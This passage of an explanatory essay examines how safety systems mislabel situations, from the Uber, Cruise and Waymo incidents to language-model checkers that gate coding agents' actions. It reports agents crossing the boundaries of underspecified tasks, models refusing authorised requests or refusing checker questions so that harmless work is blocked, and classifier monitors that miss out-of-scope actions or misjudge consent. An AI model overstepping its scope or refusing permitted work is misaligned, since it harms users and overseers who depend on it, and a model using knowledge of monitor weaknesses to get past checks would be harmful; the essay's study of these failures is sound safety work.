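The NTSB attributes the wrong labels to a design that "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict that they would cross if it kept labelling them as pedestrians and measured their speed. The missing goal would have made the woman's path harder to predict even with the right label, but it does not explain why the software took her and her bicycle for a vehicle. The list of classes may have contributed to that error, since someone pushing a bicycle is not a typical pedestrian or cyclist.

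Better sensors would not have filled this gap, because all the sensors detected something and the NTSB found no sensor failures. Someone had to anticipate that people cross roads wherever it suits them, and give the software a way to represent that. There was visible evidence of this in Tempe, where the median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath and four signs telling pedestrians not to cross there.

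### A rule against braking too soon

The car's emergency rule left even less time to respond. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70 per cent of gravitational acceleration, or increasing the braking too abruptly. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

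After that second, the car braked if the permitted braking could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because the designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Removing the delay alone would have helped little. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. If the car could have braked at the permitted maximum immediately, the impact speed would have fallen to about 18 mph. The label came too late to prevent the crash within these limits, but a different rule could have made it less severe.

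Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off, might have done much better. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, the system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. But the simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they do not show that Volvo's system would have recognised her that night. Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands.

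The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, not the labels. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. In this account, the classification errors were an expected weakness of a test system, and Uber had too few other protections against them.

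After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as permitted even if a collision is unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This result is encouraging for the same scene, but a test on a known failure cannot show which other categories of road user the software still lacked.

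### Cruise in San Francisco: the roadside as a default

The Cruise case began with correct labels. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then started to pull over with her pinned between its wheels and dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres) (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

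Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent concluded that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the impact. The decisive error came afterwards, when the software classified the collision as a side impact. This led the car to move to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop, as the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* also describes. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the car's failure to detect where the woman was and its error about its own position also contributed.

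In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, quotes Cruise as saying that after some collisions the software could make the car "attempt to pull over out of traffic instead of remaining stationary". Cruise gave the example of a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

The software's mislabeling is well established, but it is harder to tell from outside whether the software had no way to represent a person under the car or had one and failed to apply it. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that Cruise published Exponent's 86-page analysis only in redacted form.

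A car that pulls over after a collision has to drive to the roadside, and driving even a few metres is dangerous if somebody is under the car. Pulling over sounds like a conservative default because it clears the lane, which makes a second collision less likely and lets emergency vehicles through. It is probably the right thing to do after a scrape along the door.

Staying where it was would have been much safer here, but that default can also fail, since a car that stops on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station has to move. The choice between staying and moving therefore depends on how the car labels its situation. Cruise's software had to do this just after a collision, when the person it had been tracking was low on the ground and hard to detect. The default was meant to protect people when something had gone wrong, but it relied on the car correctly identifying the problem.

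A better rule would require positive evidence before the car moves again, like the label "clear" at the toy junction. Detecting no one near the car would not be enough. Before the impact, the Cruise car had tracked a pedestrian directly in its path. If she then disappeared from its readings, she was most likely under or beside the car. A rule that used this history would have kept the car still until a person had checked, but it would also leave more cars blocking traffic after minor collisions.

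### Waymo and school buses: two duties in conflict

Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses many times, without injuring anyone. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and remain stopped, for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, which are flashing red lights and a sign on an arm that swings out from the side of the bus.

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. After a media report of the incident, NHTSA opened its federal investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and considered earlier similar incidents very likely.

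Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. If a car waiting for a school bus determined that it might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, it could drive on. In the notation of the trespass example, this amounts to two duties:

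$$\textit{signals on} \Rightarrow_O \textit{stay}, \qquad \textit{impeding} \Rightarrow_O \textit{proceed}.$$

These formulas show the conflict, though Waymo's software does not contain them. The same bus can trigger both duties, and the software sometimes prioritized the wrong one.

The rule for priority vehicles predated the violations, which began with an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The release was in wide use from mid-September. The cars began labeling themselves as "impeding" someone during encounters with school buses only after this release. A bus that is letting children on or off is not trying to drive away, so the label was presumably false in many of these cases. The wrong ranking had done no visible harm until this update to a different part of the software made the label more common.

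Waymo installed a software fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. With the new software, avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying still for a bus with its signals on. This is a good repair for the fault that Waymo describes, because it works even if the software still reports "impeding" by mistake. The update also made other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, which the recall report does not specify.

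### A person gives the wrong label

The correct ranking helps only if the car has the label "signals on". On the clear morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to Waymo's remote assistance service, where people advise the cars from a distance. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. These details come from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not yet determine the cause.

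This violation looks the same from the bus as those of the previous autumn, but the known facts suggest a different fault. The car had stopped, and it moved only after a human agent wrongly answered "No". The preliminary account does not explain that answer, so the error could have come from the image the agent received, the wording of the question or inattention.

An aircraft whose shield permits no action could ask a human operator, among other options. The Waymo car was in an easier position because it could have waited. A wrong "Yes" would have delayed it until the bus drove off, while a wrong "No" sent it past children. Waymo could therefore have required a second agent to confirm any answer that allows a car to pass a bus, or kept the car in place until its own sensors registered that the stop arms were folded away.

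The remaining violations may also involve missing categories. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes Waymo as saying it has worked with the Austin school district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests Waymo wanted more examples of what active signals look like, but it does not show that an unfamiliar pattern caused any particular violation.

### Did the recall work?

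The published counts differ, partly because they cover different periods. The Austin school district had recorded 19 violations by late November 2025, a figure that a federal official cited to Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). Five of them happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo was still installing the correction until 17 November, so those five do not prove that it failed. The recall report links only 12 citations to the fault it describes, all between 25 September and 14 November. The other violations may not have led to citations, or may have had another cause.

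Later incidents are stronger evidence that the recall did not solve the whole problem. By January 2026, Austin had counted 23 violations, some after the December recall, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025 (Education Week, 2026). The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January and later began examining another Austin incident, from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

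On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had been adequate and what had caused the later incidents. It noted that most of the incidents in its file had happened after 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. It gives 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but these cannot be the full total. The Austin district dated 14 of its first 19 violations to 5 November 2025 or earlier. If those are in NHTSA's file and most of the file dates from after the correction, there must be at least 15 later incidents and at least 29 in all.

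The correction may still have helped. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months when Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year passed between then and the new inquiry. Violations could have become much rarer after the correction and still made up most of the total, because that period was so much longer. In Austin, the count rose by only four in the two months after the district's letter, although the school holidays account for some of the slowdown.

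Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). This suggests an improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it. The causes of the incidents after the recall remain undetermined.

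### How often the same errors did no harm

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash to a fraction of a second because Uber gave them the car's logs. Such a report can prove that an error is possible and show in detail how it happened, but not how common it is. Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. On many of those trips the software may well have relabelled an object beside the road and discarded its history, but if the object stayed out of the car's lane, there was no accident to investigate. Even in Tempe, if the operator had looked up and braked in time, the event could have been just another intervention noted with a tap on the car's tablet.

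School buses in Austin carry cameras that film passing vehicles, so violations there are easier to count than most driving errors. The district calculated that Waymo's cars averaged 1.5 violations a week, according to Quartz, but the number of stopped buses the cars encountered is missing. The failure rate would be 1.5 per cent if they met 100 stopped buses a week and 0.015 per cent if they met 10,000. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of such encounters for every vehicle.

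Even that number would not give the error rate of the labels. A car that fails to recognise a bus's signals may stay where it is because the traffic ahead has stopped, and the cameras then record no violation. A car can also label the bus correctly and pass it because of a badly ranked rule. To measure the error rate, Waymo would have to take a sample of ordinary encounters and compare what its software reported with what the buses were actually doing.

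The same gap makes it hard to compare the cars with human drivers. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo said it believed the November update had made its cars better than people in these situations. Human drivers break the rule too. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. But a fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses each group met, and a way of detecting violations that works equally well for both.

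Much of the evidence about causes also comes from the companies themselves. The recall report contains Waymo's account of its software. Cruise commissioned Exponent's analysis and a separate review of its dealings with regulators by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors (Smith, 2024). These interests are a reason to check the findings against logs and video where possible, though they do not make the findings wrong.

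An incomplete account can change which error an incident seems to show. When California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, its Department of Motor Vehicles said the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise acknowledged this in its statement on the reviews. Without the dragging, the record would have described a car that tracked a pedestrian correctly, could not avoid her and stopped.

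## Software agents checked by language models: rules whose terms a model judges

A software agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to run a command, edit a file, fill in a web form or send a payment. Before a call runs, a checker compares it with a set of rules and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. The call is already written as text, so the checker has an easier start than the software in a car, which has to work out from sensor readings what is in front of it.

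Program code can check some of the predicates in these rules exactly, such as whether a file is inside the project folder or a payment exceeds $100. Others, such as "destructive" or "authorised by the user", require judgement, and designers often assign them to a second language model. Judging these is much harder than GPT-4o's task at the simulated junction, which was only to name a colour.

A designer can move a predicate from one group to the other. Code can't recognise destruction in general, but it can search a command for "rm", which deletes files on many systems. This test is exact but narrower, since many other commands also destroy data.

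### AgentSpec: predicates written as code

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for rules of this kind. A rule consists of a triggering event $\eta$, a set of predicates $\mathcal{P}$ and a list of responses $\mathcal{E}$. When the event occurs, the software evaluates each predicate $p(u,\tau)$, where $u$ is the user's instruction and $\tau$ is the record of what the agent has done and plans to do next. If all the predicates are true, the software carries out the responses, which can stop the agent, ask the user, run a prescribed action or tell the model to reconsider.

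In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the user's son. The agent plans the transfer, which triggers a rule with one predicate, that the recipient is not a verified family member. The code checks whether Bob is on the list of verified family members. If he is, the predicate is false and the transfer goes through. Otherwise, the agent pauses and asks the user to confirm.

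The rule is meant to catch payments to some other Bob, such as a new employee. It will catch them if the code compares account numbers, but not if it compares names. A missing "family" label, like a missing "clear" label at the toy junction, only leads to unnecessary caution, because the agent asks the user a question it could have skipped.

Wang and colleagues wrote rules for 25 kinds of risky program and gave a coding agent 750 instructions to produce them. According to their published counts, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333, or 79 per cent. The researchers report a figure of over 90 per cent, which probably leaves out 58 programs in two categories where the agent had not written the bug it was told to write. Without those programs, the share is 91 per cent. Acting as the user, the researchers then reviewed the flagged programs and approved 17 per cent of them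 as harmless, including every flagged program in four of the categories.

They also tested a simulated household robot. One rule lets it pour liquid only onto things listed as allowed to get wet, such as houseplants. With rules like this, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87 per cent of the risky code. Some of its predicates were too narrow, such as one in a rule protecting configuration files that recognised only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, so a guideline about pouring liquids safely became a ban on all pouring. A programmer can at least find such mistakes by reading the predicates' code, which gives the same answer every time.

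### ShieldAgent: from a policy document to a weighted verdict

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, start from policy documents and use GPT-4o to turn them into logical rules. The handbook of the software company GitLab, for example, forbids users to delete confidential information without authorisation. This becomes

$$(\textit{confidential} \wedge \neg \textit{authorised}) \rightarrow \neg \textit{delete}.$$

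Suppose a web agent proposes to delete a customer list. ShieldAgent identifies the action as "delete" and retrieves the rules that mention it. It then decides whether the list is confidential and whether the user authorised the deletion, by searching the record of earlier steps or putting a yes-or-no question to a small model trained for such checks. If it finds that the list is confidential and the deletion was not authorised, a verification program reports that deleting the list would break a rule.

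The verdict also depends on how much the rule counts. Each rule $r$ has a weight $\theta_r$, learned from examples of safe and unsafe actions. The system compares the probabilities of acting and not acting, each of which is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{r\ \text{satisfied}} \theta_r\Big).$$

With a single rule of weight 2, deleting does not satisfy the rule and scores $e^0 = 1$, while not deleting satisfies it and scores $e^2 \approx 7.4$. The probabilities are therefore 0.12 for deleting and 0.88 for not deleting. The system permits an action if its probability minus the probability of not acting is at least $\varepsilon$, a tolerance the operator chooses. With $\varepsilon = -0.1$, the difference of −0.76 blocks the deletion. If the small model had wrongly answered "authorised", both options would have satisfied the rule, the difference would have been zero, and the system would have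 permitted the deletion.

The weights behind these probabilities allow for rules that were badly extracted or are less important, not for doubt about the facts. With a weight of 0.1, the difference would be only −0.05, and the system would permit the deletion although it breaks the rule. "Confidential" enters the formula as either true or false, even if the model's confidence was low. The weighted shield in the fire games, by contrast, kept a 60 per cent chance of fire as 60 per cent.

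Chen and colleagues tested the system on 1,555 pairs of recorded runs by a web agent. One run in each pair complied with every policy, and in the other they had induced a violation by tampering with the agent or the web page. Human annotators reviewed each verdict and the list of broken rules. The two columns of figures are for the two kinds of tampering:

| Method | Accuracy | Harmless runs flagged | Broken rules identified |
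|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 73% / 76% | 7.6% / 6.6% | 32% / 32% |
| GPT-4o with one rule at a time | 82% / 82% | 18.1% / 15.0% | 69% / 75% |
| ShieldAgent | 90% / 92% | 5.6% / 4.0% | 88% / 93% |

Half the runs were unsafe, so ShieldAgent's figures imply that it missed about 13 per cent of the unsafe ones. It had less effect when it advised an agent during live tasks. On GitLab, the share of successfully completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 23 to 51 per cent, so almost half still broke a rule.

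### Twenty-three rules for every action

GPT-4o flagged more harmless runs when it checked the rules one at a time, probably because each rule adds another chance of a false alarm. Beno (2026) measured this effect in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* with "decision models", which return a probability for each question without generating text. Beno works for Agent Approve, whose product uses such models.

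When the rules were one-sentence definitions, a model called Jev 1.14 detected 89 per cent of rule violations and wrongly reported a violation in 2.5 per cent of cases. Because each action was checked against 23 rules, 31 per cent of harmless actions set off at least one false alarm. The figure would have been 44 per cent if the errors had been independent, so some of them fell on the same actions.

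Beno then added examples and counterexamples to each rule. Detection of violations rose to 98 per cent, and the share of harmless actions interrupted fell to 5 per cent. Replacing the names of particular commands with general descriptions barely changed how many violations the strongest models detected. These models already had information about what the commands do, and lacked only the boundary the rule's author intended.

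Other language models supplied the correct answers. GPT-6 wrote and labelled the test cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled them again without seeing the first labels. The two models agreed on 99.9 per cent of labels, but both worked from a written rulebook, and the added examples drew on it too. The improvement therefore shows that models can apply a boundary once somebody states it, but not that users would draw it in the same place.

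### The classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. In its "auto mode", a classifier makes most of these decisions instead. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of agent actions. Actions that only read or search run without a check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. All other actions go to a classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A fast first stage either allows an action or flags it, and a second stage reasons about each flagged action before deciding.

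| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The two error rates can differ so much because they have different denominators. The first comes from 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and the second from 52 actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged later. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8 to 30 per cent. If 20 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would block about 40 harmless actions and miss 3 or 4 of the dangerous ones. It would be right more than 99 per cent of the time, mostly because nearly all the actions are harmless.

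The two-stage design also raises fewer false alarms than the first stage alone, but it misses dangerous actions more often. The second stage re-examines only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can clear those but can't flag new ones. It clears about 95 per cent of the false alarms and roughly one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of the code.

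Under its instructions, the classifier's first stage should err towards blocking, and anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, since the job might belong to somebody else. A block does much less harm here than on a taxiway, because the agent can usually try another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent has to ask the user, and if no user is present the program ends.

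### When the request leaves out the limits

The first independent test gave much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (April 2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits, such as which files to clean up. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the actions that exceeded the intended scope. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, often because the agent had edited a file in the project instead of running a command. The classifier still approved 70 per cent of the out-of-scope actions that did reach it.

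Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain much of this result in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. (They are not the group that designed the weighted shield.) In November they ran the same 128 tasks on three products. The checkers approved 54 per cent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 per cent in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93 per cent in OpenAI's Codex. They blocked authorised actions about as often as unauthorised ones.

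The correct answers came from the benchmark, which lists the permitted targets for each task. In 132 of 143 cases, the rule that made an action out of scope appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. One user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The benchmark permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership.

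A checker that strictly followed Anthropic's default would have blocked these deletions because the user had not named the files, but it would also have blocked many authorised deletions for the same reason. It could not distinguish the two without the missing rule.

Yang and colleagues therefore added the rule to the request, for instance that the agent may delete only Alex's files from one component in the development area. They put the same recorded actions to the checkers again. Errors of both kinds fell:

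| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

(The "before" figures differ from the first run because the checkers do not always repeat their verdicts.)

Stronger models did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to reduce Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1 out of 24, but it had refused to answer any second-stage question, and Claude Code counts a refusal as a block. False blocks rose from 23 to 134 among 224 authorised actions in another set of tasks.

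Some of the remaining errors occurred because the checker did not receive relevant facts. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier search. Claude Code's classifier does not receive such outputs, because they may contain text planted to mislead it. In a separate test with the rule stated, ten model set-ups missed 60 per cent of wrongful cancellations without the outputs and 4 per cent with them.

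In Codex, by contrast, the checker's label was correct, but the decision procedure let low risk make up for missing permission. The checker rates both how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is. With the rule stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky.

### What "authorised" refers to

A checker with access to the command and the files can in principle judge correctly whether a command is "destructive", because the term describes what the command does. Whether the command is "authorised" depends on how it relates to something the user said or meant, so the user may have wanted one command but not an identical one run in an identical folder.

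*SudoBench* (2026) tests this with pairs of requests, one authorised and one not, that look the same until the model receives information about who may do what. Without that information, models carried out both requests in 55 per cent of pairs and neither in 34 per cent. With it, they still refused some authorised requests. In 22 per cent of the failures, the model refused because the data seemed sensitive, for example personnel department data, even though people who work in personnel have permission to read it.

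Sometimes the user has a definite intention but has not written it down. A checker can then be wrong about a fact, much as a camera can miss a pedestrian behind a van. At other times the user never thought about the question. Someone who types "clean up old branches" may have no view on whether this includes the copies on a shared server. There is then no intention to detect, and the uncertainty is more like the dispute over whether a bicycle is a vehicle. It is easier to resolve than that dispute, because the user alone is entitled to decide and is often available to ask.

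Agents tend not to wait for that decision. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a test of 69 kinds of underspecified task, found that they usually went ahead and that 56 to 68 per cent of runs crossed at least one boundary.

### Asking the user

Asking the user seems to be the obvious default when consent is unclear. An action the user approves becomes formally authorised, but it may not be what the user wanted if they didn't read the question. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

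Many users do not read permission requests closely. In one survey of software practitioners, 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 34 per cent skim them and 21 per cent approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that even among those who carefully review the code an agent writes, 61 per cent often approve at least one type of action without looking closely.

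The questions can also be hard to answer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor replace one prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

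The experiment probably overstates the gap. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose by clicking through. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which favours a classifier whose main weakness is judging consent. Auto mode missed 11 per cent of these commands but more than half of the out-of-scope actions in the November test.

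People did better in an experiment with fewer and plainer questions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Judging from the published differences, participants who approved each action separately blocked about 60 per cent of the excessive actions, and an automatic reviewer blocked about 54 per cent.

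A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked only about 40 per cent of excessive actions. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the agent was about to act, and they approved most of what they were asked about. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

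Yan also built a classifier to apply such rules to real tools, and it refers low-confidence labels to the user. This precaution is sensible if the user reads the prompt. But Anthropic's testers caught one dangerous command in seven, and at that rate users would approve most of the dangerous commands the classifier was unsure about.

Asking the user earlier may make better use of their attention. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They can also settle what "old branches" covers when they review a plan. When Yang and colleagues gave the agents themselves the missing limits and reran the 128 tasks on all three products, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. However, the researchers had written those limits from the benchmark's answers, so they were complete. A real user may not think to exclude a colleague's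 files until the agent is about to delete them.
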